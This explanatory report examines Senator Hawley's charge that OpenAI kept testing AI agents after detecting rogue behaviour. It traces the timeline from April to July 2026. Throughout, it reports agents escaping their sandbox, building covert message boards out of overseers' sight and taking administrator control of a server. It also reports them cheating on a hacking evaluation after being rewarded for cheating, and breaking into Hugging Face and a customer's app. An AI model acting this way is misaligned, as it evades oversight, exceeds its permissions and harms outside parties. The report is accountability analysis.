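# Senator Hawley's charge that OpenAI recklessly kept testing AI agents after detecting rogue behavior

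## What does Hawley accuse OpenAI of?

Senator Josh Hawley accuses OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, of recklessly continuing to test AI agents after its staff had seen them misbehave. He made the charge in a letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dated September 9, 2026. Two months earlier, agents that OpenAI was testing had gained access to the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI admitted this in July. Hawley's complaint is mostly about the weeks before the break-in, when he says the company had enough warning but let the tests continue.

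An agent is an AI model that uses tools to work through a task over many steps without a person directing each one. "Rogue behavior" is Hawley's phrase for agents acting outside their task and permissions, in this case by messaging each other, going onto the internet and breaking into computers, all without authorization.

### The tests and the break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation of 898 tasks. An evaluation measures what a model can do, while a training run changes the model's behavior by rewarding some of its attempts at tasks. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI found that cheating had worked for the main model in earlier training runs, which made its cheating worse in the evaluation. Accounts of the incident also mix up training and evaluation. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN 79*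 reports that OpenAI fixed its systems in early July and then continued training the models, whereas Hawley's charge, as he worded it, concerns the evaluations.

An internal-only OpenAI research model carried out most of the attack. OpenAI calls it IM1, while METR, a group that tests AI models and helped study the incident, calls it HPIM. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, played a smaller part. Both models ran with some usual safeguards turned down. OpenAI's first public post, which Common Dreams quoted in July, described them as having "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes".

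Developers have a sensible reason to make a model less likely to refuse requests, such as breaking into a computer, when they test its hacking skill. If the model refuses the tasks, its score reflects its reluctance rather than its skill, which the developer needs to know because an outsider might one day steal the model or persuade it to help. But with refusals turned down, safety depends more on the environment where the model runs. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* points out that this environment proved weaker than the safeguards OpenAI had switched off, which by the company's own figures cut the models' propensity to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A sign that the environment is failing to contain the model is therefore more serious during such a test than it would be with a product that still has its refusals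 in place.

OpenAI relied on a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should have kept the agents away from the internet and from each other. The agents got the software packages they needed for their work from Artifactory, a shared server that OpenAI ran. They improvised a message board on that server by leaving notes for one another, and later used flaws in the server to reach the internet. According to the Center for AI Safety, this seems to have started when researchers failed to give a model a file it needed, and the model tried to ask other models whether they had it.

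A developer can also watch what agents do inside a sandbox. One method is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system checks a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehavior. The Next Web reports that after the incident, OpenAI committed to using it across its advanced training and inference (the running of finished models).

Between July 11 and July 13, the agents broke into Hugging Face. They had been trying to cheat on ExploitGym by looking for solutions online. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the machines behind its live service, and took four private repositories of code or data. The Iowa Attorney General (2026), in a letter to OpenAI that August, called it a "multi-day hacking intrusion". Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew the intruders were its own agents. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes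 technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), an internal monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19, OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on July 20, and it said so publicly on July 21.

Two long accounts followed on August 26, a technical report by OpenAI and an outside investigation of the agents' behavior by two METR staff and one scientist from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The investigators counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board and about 700 that attacked Hugging Face. Hawley takes most of his evidence from OpenAI's report, and one of his complaints is that OpenAI let the outside investigators see too little.

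### The letter

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chairs the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Subcommittee on Disaster Management. He treats the break-in as a sign that worse could follow. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reports that Hawley asked what might happen if agents hacked critical infrastructure, banks or utilities, and then asked Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" Hawley's office announced an investigation into "Hacking" and the "Existential Risk of AI Products".

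The second half of that title comes from that week's news. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the first report of the letter, Hawley cited three researchers at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, who had publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Those warnings help explain the timing of his letter, but they are not evidence of what anyone at OpenAI knew in May or July, so they don't support the charge of recklessness.

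His evidence is narrower. Hawley wrote that he opened the investigation because of "new, disturbing evidence", which Axios identifies as the findings of OpenAI's internal investigation. His main evidence therefore comes from the company he is investigating, which helps him in one way, since OpenAI can hardly dispute its own chronology. But a report written after the event puts what staff saw at the time on the same timeline as what investigators later pieced together, so readers can easily mistake the date on which the agents did something for the date on which somebody at OpenAI knew about it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), working from what OpenAI had said by August 10, reported that staff "didn't notice for weeks" that the agents were colluding. A month later, Hawley wrote that OpenAI knew by May.

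The letter's wording, here and below, is as the press quoted it. The longest extract is in International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026). Hawley called it alarming enough that agents had gone rogue. Worse, in his view, was the evidence that the company "knew" about this and "let the evaluations continue anyway". He supported this with three dated points:

- OpenAI was aware by May 2026 that agents had been communicating through message boards it had not approved.
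- Agents had found a way, on June 26, to gain administrator access to OpenAI's "software repository manager" (that is, Artifactory) and were leaving each other messages through it.
- Between July 4 and July 7, OpenAI's leadership knew that a high volume of agents were gaining administrator access to a compromised testing environment. It rebuilt the server anyway and "approved restarting evaluations without understanding what the agents were doing".

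Hawley's May and July points are both about what OpenAI knew. The July point goes further because it names a group of people (the leadership) and a decision they made. The June point, at least in the words the press printed, is only about what the agents did. Hawley does not write there that anyone at OpenAI knew of it on June 26, and according to the Center for AI Safety, the company learned of the agents' administrator access from a service outage on July 4. If that is right, the June date is part of the history of the break-in but does not support the charge that OpenAI ignored a warning.

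There is also some tension in Hawley's point about July. He makes the serious criticism that the leadership restarted "without understanding what the agents were doing", but in the sentence before it he says OpenAI "knew" of rogue behavior. Both can be true if OpenAI knew that something was badly wrong but not what it was. On that reading, he is accusing OpenAI of going ahead without understanding the problem, which is a more careful accusation than the headline version.

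### What he wants from OpenAI

Hawley gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions, which Axios says concern the incident and the steps the company took in response. He requested documents too, including records of OpenAI's policies, procedures and handling of rogue AI activity, according to the Reuters account published by Deccan Chronicle as *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. Kapko reports that Hawley also asked for detailed internal communications and the reasoning behind the leaders' decisions. These bear most directly on the charge because they would show what information people had when they approved the July restart.

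The Next Web says it is still unexplained why the evaluations restarted, who authorized the restart, and whom, if anyone, staff told about what they had seen in late May. These are the outlet's questions, not Hawley's, though they concern the same decision. The outlet also cautions that Hawley's letter, which has sixteen questions and a deadline, is not a subpoena, and that letters from Congress often bring in documents without any answers in them.

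Hawley wrote that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" in its account of the incident. He also accused the company of giving the outside investigators too little information and too few resources, which left them with "limited visibility" into what led up to the attack and what came after it. Axios itself calls the outside investigation incomplete and limited in scope. Others had already called for more disclosure. In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, Forlini (2026) reported in July that people in the industry were demanding it, and Representative Greg Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, complained to Altman on September 2 that OpenAI had still not released the agents' logs.

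The gaps are awkward for Hawley as well as for OpenAI. His account of who knew what, and when, depends on a document that he himself describes as heavily redacted. The missing passages might support him, or they might equally show a few engineers looking at a puzzling fault.

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans responded that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to the Associated Press story *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), carried by ABC News.

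Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026), a Connecticut Democrat, also wrote to Altman on September 9, the same date as Hawley's letter. He cited new evidence that the agents' campaign to evade safeguards was wider than OpenAI had disclosed and included hijacking public websites to coordinate. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* gives his deadline as September 24, which is earlier than Hawley's. Both senators are concerned about restrictions on the outside investigators, but Blumenthal focuses on how far the misbehavior spread, while Hawley focuses on the decision to go on testing.

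Hawley, a Republican committee chair, was a new kind of critic for OpenAI. Until then, most of the pressure on the company had come from Democrats and state attorneys general. The Next Web lists 23 questions from House Democrats led by Casar, a demand from 15 states that OpenAI preserve evidence, and a broader inquiry by 42 attorneys general.

### What the word "reckless" is attached to

News outlets quote Hawley's word "reckless" on its own, and each applies it to something slightly different. The Reuters text in Deccan Chronicle applies it to OpenAI's continued testing after the company had detected rogue behavior. Axios reports that Hawley faulted the company for "not taking more drastic action" once researchers knew that the agents had gone rogue. Kapko applies the word to the leadership's activities before the breach, and International Business Times applies it to "the actions" in general,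 right after the three dated points.

The first two accusations require different defenses. If OpenAI's fault was continuing to test the agents, it has to show either that it had not detected the rogue behavior or that it did not continue testing afterward. If its fault was failing to do more, it can admit that it detected the behavior and kept testing, and still defend itself by pointing to July, when it took away the agents' administrator privileges and patched and rebuilt the server. The dispute is then over whether those steps were enough and what more a careful company would have done.

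Hawley's wording allows both readings. He wrote that OpenAI "let the evaluations continue", and also that its leadership "approved restarting" them. Tests can continue because nobody thinks to stop them, but somebody has to approve a restart. The first description fits the May sighting and the second fits the July decision, and OpenAI could be blameless over one and badly at fault over the other.

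So the charge is really four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. **OpenAI detected the behavior.** Everything here depends on who saw what, and on which date. The Next Web, summarizing the technical report, has an internal team in late May noticing an agent on an unauthorized message board and on the internet, without grasping what it meant. One team's observation of one agent is some way short of a company knowing that its agents were organizing. By the first week of July the evidence was far harder to miss.
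2. **OpenAI continued.** Nobody disputes that evaluations ran again in July after the company had rebuilt the server. What is open is whether going back to work after a repair is the same thing as carrying on regardless.
3. **Continuing led to the breach.** In one sense this is obvious, since agents that are not running cannot attack anyone, and the break-in came within a week of the restart. But the agents also quickly set up their message board again on the rebuilt server. A better repair might have prevented the attack with the tests still running, and in that case the fault would lie in the repair more than in the decision to go on.
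4. **Doing so was reckless.** This is a judgment about the people who decided, and it asks more than the other three. The letter from House Democrats that Representative Casar's office published in August had raised only "potential negligence". In ordinary use a negligent person fails to notice a danger that they should have noticed, while a reckless one sees it and goes ahead. Hawley's word therefore needs OpenAI to have understood at least roughly what it was risking. The company has conceded, in a line that Fortune quotes, that with hindsight "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". That is an admission of missed signals, and it fits negligence at least as well as it fits recklessness.

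## What had OpenAI staff seen before July?

OpenAI says its staff saw something wrong twice before July. Around May 26, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and also noticed internet access that OpenAI had not permitted. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Almost everything else the public knows about those months comes from records that investigators reviewed after the break-in.

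### From the first file to the outage

OpenAI's technical report covers this period twice, in a narrative that starts on May 8 and in a list of key events, timed to the minute, that starts on April 20. The narrative gives the two sightings only a few sentences in total, and the list omits them. The table below combines both versions. "None on record" means that OpenAI doesn't mention anyone seeing the event at the time, though someone may have.

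| What the agents did | Did anyone at OpenAI see it then? | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| April 20: wrote the first known file to Artifactory | None on record | Nothing on record |
| May 8: tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed | None on record | Nothing on record |
| May 12: left the first note, asking other agents for a missing file | None on record | Nothing on record |
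| May 13: found notes like it and added their own, which began the message board | None on record | Nothing on record |
| May 26: reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory | Yes, around this date. An internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of disallowed internet access | OpenAI does not say |
| June 4 to 17: reached more outside and internal services, and began talking on a second copy of Artifactory | None on record | Nothing on record |
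| June 26: gained administrator access to Artifactory and created accounts | None on record until July 5 | Nothing on record until July 5 |
| June 27 (date of the alert): probed other machines on the research network | Yes. A monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| June 29: began running their own commands on the Artifactory server | None on record until July 5 | Nothing on record until July 5 |
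| July 4: overloaded Artifactory until it went down | Yes, through the outage | Opened a security incident on July 5 |

OpenAI calls the April 20 file the earliest "confirmed" event of 2026, so there may be older ones. It is also the least explained, since OpenAI doesn't say what the file contained or what the agent was working on. Agents were only supposed to fetch packages from the server, but they shared it, so one agent could find a file that another had left there. That made the server a possible way around the isolation between sandboxes, though nothing suggests that this first agent intended to use it that way.

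On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. It had no internet access, which made the task impossible, though OpenAI says this was unintentional. After trying for a long time, the agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the files for it. The attempt failed but left another file on the server.

Four days later, a different agent was missing a protein database file. It guessed that an agent in another environment might have a copy and left a note on Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes reasoning in which the agent considered leaving a note but wasn't hopeful, adding "but likely no". By the next day, other agents were finding such notes.

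The agents didn't have to hack anything to write on the message board. OpenAI had given them a shared login for downloading packages, and the same login let them leave files. This helps explain why nobody noticed at first, since permitted activity from a valid login is unlikely to set off an alarm. The channel existed because of how OpenAI had set up the server, and the company could have closed it without knowing anything about clever agents.

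OpenAI's agents were also using other people's credentials on Hugging Face more than six weeks before the July break-in. On May 13, an agent that did have internet access looked there for the same protein file, using an access token that somebody else had accidentally exposed. On May 26, within three hours of the first successful escape through Artifactory, other agents used exposed tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a small program there that fetched web pages for them. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the intrusion that Hugging Face disclosed in July, and attributes it to an unrelated research workload, which may be right.

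The agents' access widened steadily in June. On the morning of June 26 (all times are in UTC), agents were using the message board to share exact instructions for getting out through Artifactory. That evening they used another flaw to become administrators of the server, and within half an hour they had made two administrator accounts. In reasoning that OpenAI later published, one agent expressed surprise that a login meant for reading had such powers: "Holy shit reader is ADMIN?" Three days later the agents could run their own commands on the server, and they kept that ability until the outage.

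### Training runs and evaluations

Hawley wrote that OpenAI knew about rogue behavior and "let the evaluations continue anyway". "Evaluations" is probably the wrong word for May. OpenAI says that over May and June it began training runs for several research models that it never intended to release. One of them became IM1, the model behind most of the July attack. The message board and the first internet access began during those runs. The agents with the spreadsheet and the protein file were also in training. The first ExploitGym evaluation in the narrative is on June 26.

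OpenAI's accounts differ on whether the agent of May 12 was being trained or evaluated. In its list of key events, OpenAI writes that the agent asked for a file missing from its "evaluation", but in the narrative of the same document and in the blog post, it places the agent in a training run. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news story about the technical report, places it in a "testing environment". The list is probably wrong, because OpenAI's other two descriptions agree and the longer explanation only makes sense if the agent was in training.

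The difference matters because rewarding a model for cheating in training makes it more likely to cheat again. OpenAI's investigators found cases where agents had been rewarded this way. In one, an agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time, but the site gave it no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the post and received a reward.

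They also measured how often agents communicated without authorization during one of the training runs that contributed to IM1. The overall rate stayed roughly level, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents passing data to each other, rose sharply. The agents that built a new message board in July had trained while the old one was up and the route to the internet was open. OpenAI thinks that reinforcing such improvised channels in training probably made the model more likely to think of using Artifactory this way later.

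It would be unfair to assume anyone knew all of this in May, but it changes what was at stake when a team saw an agent on the message board. If the team was watching a training run, not intervening risked teaching the model the behavior as well as letting it happen. OpenAI doesn't say what kind of run it was, but a training run is more likely because most of the May activity it describes took place in training.

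A brief in OODA Loop's *What Happened* concludes, more harshly, that models in training had built the message board "without the excuse of" taking a cybersecurity test. The point has some merit. Staff running a hacking test expect to see hacking and have to work out whether an agent has gone beyond the exercise, whereas an agent filling in a spreadsheet has no reason to attack a server. So Hawley's wording doesn't fit the May events very well, but correcting it doesn't help OpenAI much.

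### What the internal team saw in late May

The evidence for the first sighting is one sentence from OpenAI. The company says that around the time of the May 26 escape, one of its teams saw an agent taking part in "message board activity" and "instances of disallowed internet access". It repeats this twice in its blog post, in nearly the same words, without adding detail.

The public doesn't know which team it was, what its job was, or on which day it saw the agent. It also doesn't know whether the team found the agent by reading transcripts, through an automated flag or by chance. Agents were reaching the internet in more than one way on May 26, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the team saw the route through Artifactory, the activity on Hugging Face or something else. It doesn't say whom the team told, if anyone, or whether it did anything in response.

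The team's understanding is just as hard to establish. In its blog post, OpenAI says that at the time "the broader containment and alignment implications" of the message board and the internet access "were not yet understood". The sentence comes in a passage about early July, so it seems to cover the whole period up to the restart. It doesn't identify who failed to understand. Perhaps the late-May team grasped the problem but couldn't get anyone to listen, or took what it saw for a curiosity.

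The second of those is easy to believe about the message board. The team saw one agent, and the name "message board" makes sense only once you know that hundreds of agents ended up using it. Someone looking at a few strangely worded files in May could have missed that together they formed a conversation. It is harder to believe about the internet access. If an agent gets internet access in a run that isn't supposed to have it, the sandbox has failed, and anyone can see that without understanding how agents cooperate. Of everything staff are known to have seen in May, this most clearly called for a response.

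In OpenAI's sentence, "disallowed" is an adjective, meaning that the team observed internet access that the rules did not allow. CyberScoop wrote that the team "observed message board activity and disallowed internet access that month", which a reader can easily take to mean that the team saw the agents' messages and then cut off their internet access. That would partly answer Hawley, because OpenAI would have acted within days. But nothing in the record shows anyone blocking the access, and the agents were certainly still reaching the internet on June 4. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) correctly describes agents going online "when they weren't allowed to".

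The other mistake makes OpenAI look worse. According to the summary line of *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company saw models escaping in late May "and let the evaluation run". This combines two events that happened a month apart. OpenAI does not describe any decision in May, about an evaluation or anything else. The advice to let a run continue came on June 27, about a different alarm and, as far as anyone can tell, from different people.

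OpenAI has not said what the team did after the sighting, so it is unclear whether the sighting confirms Hawley's claim that OpenAI was aware by May.

### The alert of June 27

The second sighting is better documented. On June 27, one of OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tools detected something systematically probing machines in the research environment, as an intruder would to find a way in. Responders investigated and linked the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation that was, in OpenAI's words, "using Artifactory as an improvised message board and a network pivot". (A pivot is a machine that an intruder uses to reach others.) The on-call staff then advised that stopping the run "was not required".

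The technical report's account of that day can be read two ways. The responders may have worked out that day that agents were leaving each other messages on Artifactory and moving through the network from there, and still advised letting the run continue. Or they may have worked out only that the probing came from an ExploitGym run, and OpenAI added the description of what that run was doing from what it learned later. Axios takes the first reading, as would most readers, but the technical report is a reconstruction written with knowledge of every later discovery. The responders' notes from that day would settle which reading is right.

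How harshly to judge the responders depends on what they knew. If they knew only that a hacking test had set off a hacking alert, their advice was an understandable mistake. Security staff deal with many alarms by finding the cause, and the evaluation may have seemed to explain this one. That is a guess, since OpenAI doesn't explain the advice. If they knew about the messages and the pivot, they are much harder to excuse. With the models' refusals turned down, the sandbox was the main barrier between the agents and other systems, and the alert was a sign that the agents were getting around it.

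Whichever reading is right, the responders seem to have missed the most serious problem, which was that the agents had become administrators of Artifactory on the evening of June 26. OpenAI says that when responders investigated again on July 5, after the outage, they were "this time finding evidence" of unauthorized accounts and other changes to the server. "This time" implies that they had found no such evidence in June. The accounts already existed then, since the agents had made them the day before the alert. But the agents did not start running their own commands on the server until June 29, so the people on call on June 27 were looking at an earlier and less alarming stage of the same break-in.

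It is also unclear who decided to continue the evaluation. Axios writes that on-call staff "determined" that it could go on, but OpenAI's word is "advised", which suggests that someone else may have made the decision. That could have been the researchers who owned the run, or a manager. It is possible, too, that nobody asked for the advice and it was only recorded in a ticket. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run, which suggests that the old rules were vague on both.

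The three dated points that the press quoted from Hawley's letter go from the agents' administrator access on June 26 to the leadership's decisions in July. They omit the June 27 alert, which is odd because it fits his accusation better than anything that happened in May. Staff had noticed misbehavior in an evaluation and considered stopping it, but the run continued. The alert doesn't implicate OpenAI's leadership, however, since OpenAI mentions only on-call staff.

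OpenAI's blog post mentions the late-May sighting twice but never mentions the alert, and its timeline goes straight from June 26 to July 4. Someone who read only the post would think staff had seen one puzzling thing in May and then nothing until the server went down.

### What reached the security leaders

OpenAI first described the message board publicly in early August, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI accepted the organizers' invitation to present the new details there instead of publishing a written report, which is what companies usually do after a security incident. The account at that stage matched WIRED's headline, *OpenAI didn’t notice its AI agents using a message board*. Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, supported that account in a post on X that month. He wrote of the early July investigation that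 "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point", and that what investigators believed then was wildly different from what they know now.

Three weeks after Black Hat, the technical report showed that a team at OpenAI had seen message board activity in May. This contradicts Stuckey's statement if by "we" he meant the company. He may have meant only himself and the other people in charge of security, in which case his statement matches the report, where OpenAI says that the existence of the board and the significance of the agents' messages "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" while they dealt with the outage.

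Nobody has explained publicly why they didn't know. In May, a team working on models may have treated a model's strange behavior as a research problem and not called security. June is harder to explain, because incident responders investigated the alert, and they presumably worked for the same leaders who had not heard of a message board eight days later. Either the responders hadn't recognized the message board, which supports the kinder reading of their advice, or they had and didn't pass the information on. When a reporter asked about the gap, an OpenAI spokesperson repeated the line about the benefit of hindsight and said the company was still working on its response processes.

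OpenAI has admitted that it handled early warning signs poorly, more plainly in its blog post than in the technical report published the same day. In the report, it says that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, which concedes little. In the blog post, it says that they "should have", and that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated the signs contributed to the incident. This amounts to conceding that people who had the information ought to have acted on it or passed it on. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, count the late-May sighting as the earliest of several missed chances.

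An outsider can't learn more than that from either document. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, fairly complained that the technical report contains essentially no reasoning from OpenAI's employees. OpenAI gives the minute when agents created each administrator account, but not the day when its team saw an agent on the message board. Other things may be missing too. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported in September that agents had also used an outside site as a message board earlier in the year, which OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters had found it.

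### Warnings about monitoring

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives "months before" the incident to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story republished by India's Business Standard. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed.

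In these emails, employees were warning about a weakness in how OpenAI monitored its models. They didn't report seeing an agent do anything, so the emails don't establish that OpenAI had detected rogue behavior. The emails are also only loosely connected to IM1, because the executives were discussing how to get models released on schedule and OpenAI never meant to release IM1, although GPT-5.6 Sol is a public product. Still, if the Times has described the emails correctly, senior people had heard that the monitoring of tests was inadequate and had chosen speed. That bears on what they should have foreseen, and it involves more senior people than either sighting does.

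*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times story, reports that employees said Stuckey and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved. OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) dates the first complaints about the company's security to before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, but those are too early and too general to be much evidence about this case.

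The two employees turned out to be right on the specific point in the emails. Before the incident, OpenAI was already using chain-of-thought monitoring on many of its most advanced training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on the evaluations that led to the attack. OpenAI doesn't say whether it monitored the training runs of May and June. It may not have, since it says in the technical report that its monitoring had concentrated on coding, with less attention to research workloads. If it did, the system that read the agents' reasoning either missed them discussing notes and ways onto the internet or flagged it to somebody. The team that saw the agent in late May must have learned of it somehow.

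## Why did testing resume on July 7, and why was the attack missed until July 19?

OpenAI resumed testing on July 7 because it had closed the hole that agents had used to take over Artifactory and believed this had solved the problem. It then missed the attack on Hugging Face because it was not monitoring the agents' reasoning and, as far as anyone has disclosed, its security tools raised no alarm until July 19. Hawley's charge fits the restart much better than the days that followed.

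### The outage and the repair

Artifactory went down late on July 4 because agents had overloaded it. While restoring it the next day, staff noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC. They found an unauthorized user account that gave agents lasting access, unauthorized storage areas, plug-ins that could run commands on the server, and changes to its settings. OpenAI calls this an administrator-level compromise, meaning that the agents had the same control over the server as the people who ran it. The agents had held that control for more than a week by the time staff discovered it.

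Hawley's charge depends on whether staff knew at this point that agents were responsible. OpenAI doesn't say so explicitly, but there is little doubt that they knew, because they revoked the agents' credentials and restricted what agents could ask the server to do. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), a report on the company's Black Hat talk, the investigation that followed the outage showed that agents had compromised the server. So OpenAI had detected serious rogue behavior, in Hawley's sense, by July 5 or soon after.

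OpenAI worked fast. It took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage, and had a rebuilt one running by 01:16 UTC on July 6, less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. The same day it reported the flaw behind the takeover to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. The repairs did what OpenAI meant them to do, at least for a while:

| What OpenAI did on July 5 and 6 | What happened next |
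|---|---|
| Blocked the flaw that had let agents become administrators | Attempts to become administrator again on July 9 failed. Agents succeeded on July 13 through a different flaw |
| Removed the shared login from new research work | Agents built a new message board that needed no login |
| Limited the requests that agents could send to the server | Three attempts to reach the internet failed on July 6. Agents got through at 00:06 UTC on July 8 |
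| Switched to a new, empty server, which erased the message board | Agents were exchanging messages again by the afternoon of July 8 |

OpenAI also paused "a number of evaluations" during the repair, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor METR says which evaluations these were or whether any training runs stopped, so some agents may have kept working throughout. The three failed attempts to reach the internet came around midday on July 6, the day before the cybersecurity evaluations resumed. OpenAI doesn't say who made these attempts, but if agents made them, the agents were already trying to get out of the rebuilt server.

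### What the repair left alone

Rebuilding a server and changing the passwords shuts out an ordinary intruder. Here the intruders were the agents the server existed to serve, so restarting the evaluations let them back in. OpenAI had treated the takeover as a software fault and fixed it, but its account of those two days doesn't address the agents' readiness to look for such faults.

The conditions that had pushed agents to look for ways to cheat also remained. IM1, which had trained while the old message board was up, went back to ExploitGym, which included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. METR explains that many of the tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way, and that an agent with an impossible task searches widely for ways to cheat. OpenAI found only after the attack that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the new message board came from those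 198, but its earlier scores would have shown that no model was solving them.

The agents also still shared one server. METR's understanding is that JFrog didn't design Artifactory to keep one user's activity hidden from another. Agents could build the new message board with the minimal permissions they needed to install packages, so blocking the known flaw could not have stopped them from building it. The server also kept its own internet connection, which it needed to download packages, and agents soon found another way to make it fetch things for them.

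OpenAI's researchers started with several large ExploitGym experiments, running at least tens of thousands of agents in parallel, many of them for days. Running a few dozen agents and having somebody read their transcripts would have cost much less as a way to find out whether the repair had worked.

Of the omissions in OpenAI's response, outside security experts have most sharply criticized the lack of new monitoring. OpenAI mentions none among the changes it made on July 5 and 6. Jake Williams, an expert in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), argues that the security team clearly knew agents were exploiting Artifactory and still failed to add monitoring to catch them doing it again. Williams calls this "nothing short of negligence", a milder charge than Hawley's charge of recklessness. OpenAI's list of changes may be incomplete,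 and staff could have added an alert that never went off. But agents took over the same server again on July 13 and nobody at OpenAI is known to have noticed for six days, so it's hard to believe that anyone was watching it closely.

### What the responders could have found out

OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response didn't know about the message board in early July. That is hard to reconcile with its own account of the June 27 alert, though the responders that day may not have recognized the board either. Even so, July 5 was the second time in little over a week that a security alarm had been traced to agents under test. A bad server setting might explain one such alarm, but after the second, someone should have asked what the agents were doing.

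At METR's request, OpenAI shared the transcript of the agent it believes was the first to become an administrator, on June 26. In it, the agent discovers a message board and remarks that agents with different tasks are using it to help one another. Anyone who read that transcript on July 5 would have learned what the incident leaders say they didn't know. OpenAI hasn't said whether staff had identified that agent by then, or whether they read any agent's reasoning before they restarted the evaluations. Staff had also kept a copy of the old server's storage, which presumably contained the messages.

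It is also unclear how the old message board disappeared. Axios, reporting on a talk at Black Hat, wrote that OpenAI "cleared the message board". Willison (2026), working from a video of the same talk, wrote in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI deleted the messages. If staff deleted them on purpose, somebody knew in early July that they were there. But OpenAI says in its August blog post that clearing the board was a "side effect" of rebuilding the server.

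The agents' messages were more likely deleted as a side effect. That fits OpenAI's statement to METR that switching to a fresh server wiped everything, and Stuckey's statement that investigators didn't know about the agents' covert communications at that point. People summarizing a talk can easily describe a consequence as if it were intended. Still, the internal records Hawley has requested are worth checking, because a note from July 5 or 6 about deleting agents' messages would badly undermine OpenAI's account of what its leaders knew.

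### Who approved the restart?

Nobody has said publicly why testing resumed. METR writes that "OpenAI gave approval to restart experiments" on July 7 but does not say who approved it. METR had agreed with OpenAI not to assess how the company investigated the incident, so it probably relied on OpenAI's account of the approval. The first runs that METR saw began around 21:00 UTC that day, about two days after staff opened the security incident.

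The decision to resume testing is at the center of a Senate inquiry, but in its technical report OpenAI writes only that the evaluations "resumed". The report's list of key events gives the minute when the rebuilt server came online and the minute when agents first got past it, but has no entry for the restart in between. The timeline in OpenAI's blog post also omits the restart.

Hawley blames OpenAI's leadership. The only leaders OpenAI mentions in connection with those days are those in charge of incident detection and response, and it describes what they failed to notice but doesn't say they approved anything. Hawley also wrote that the leadership knew of a high volume of agents gaining administrator access. OpenAI instead describes a high volume of activity on a server where agents had gained such access, and it doesn't say how many agents had it.

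How bad the decision to resume testing looks depends on who made it. The security leaders knew about the takeover but, if OpenAI is right, not about the message board. A research manager might have heard only that the server was working again, or might have been one of the few people who knew what a colleague had seen in May. Or nobody may have weighed the question, and the approval may have been a routine sign-off once the server was back. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who decides on "approving restoration" after such an incident, which suggests the responsibility wasn't clear in July.

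OpenAI hasn't explained why it resumed testing on July 7, beyond saying that the fixes were in place. The New York Times described emails in which executives put speed first, which suggests one possible pressure, though the emails may not have concerned IM1. OpenAI largely concedes Hawley's more specific complaint, that it restarted "without understanding what the agents were doing". It says that it did not yet understand the wider implications of the message board and the internet access when the evaluations resumed.

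### From the restart to the break-in

Agents were on the internet about three hours after the first runs began. The main events of the next eleven days, in UTC, were these:

- **July 8:** At 00:06, agents reached a public website where programmers track software bugs. By 17:00 some of them were exchanging messages through the rebuilt server, and at about 23:00 one agent started what became the main message board.
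- **July 9:** Two agents separately broke out of their sandboxes into the machines that hosted them. OpenAI's network controls stopped one of these from going online, but it got around them through Artifactory. Agents also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service.
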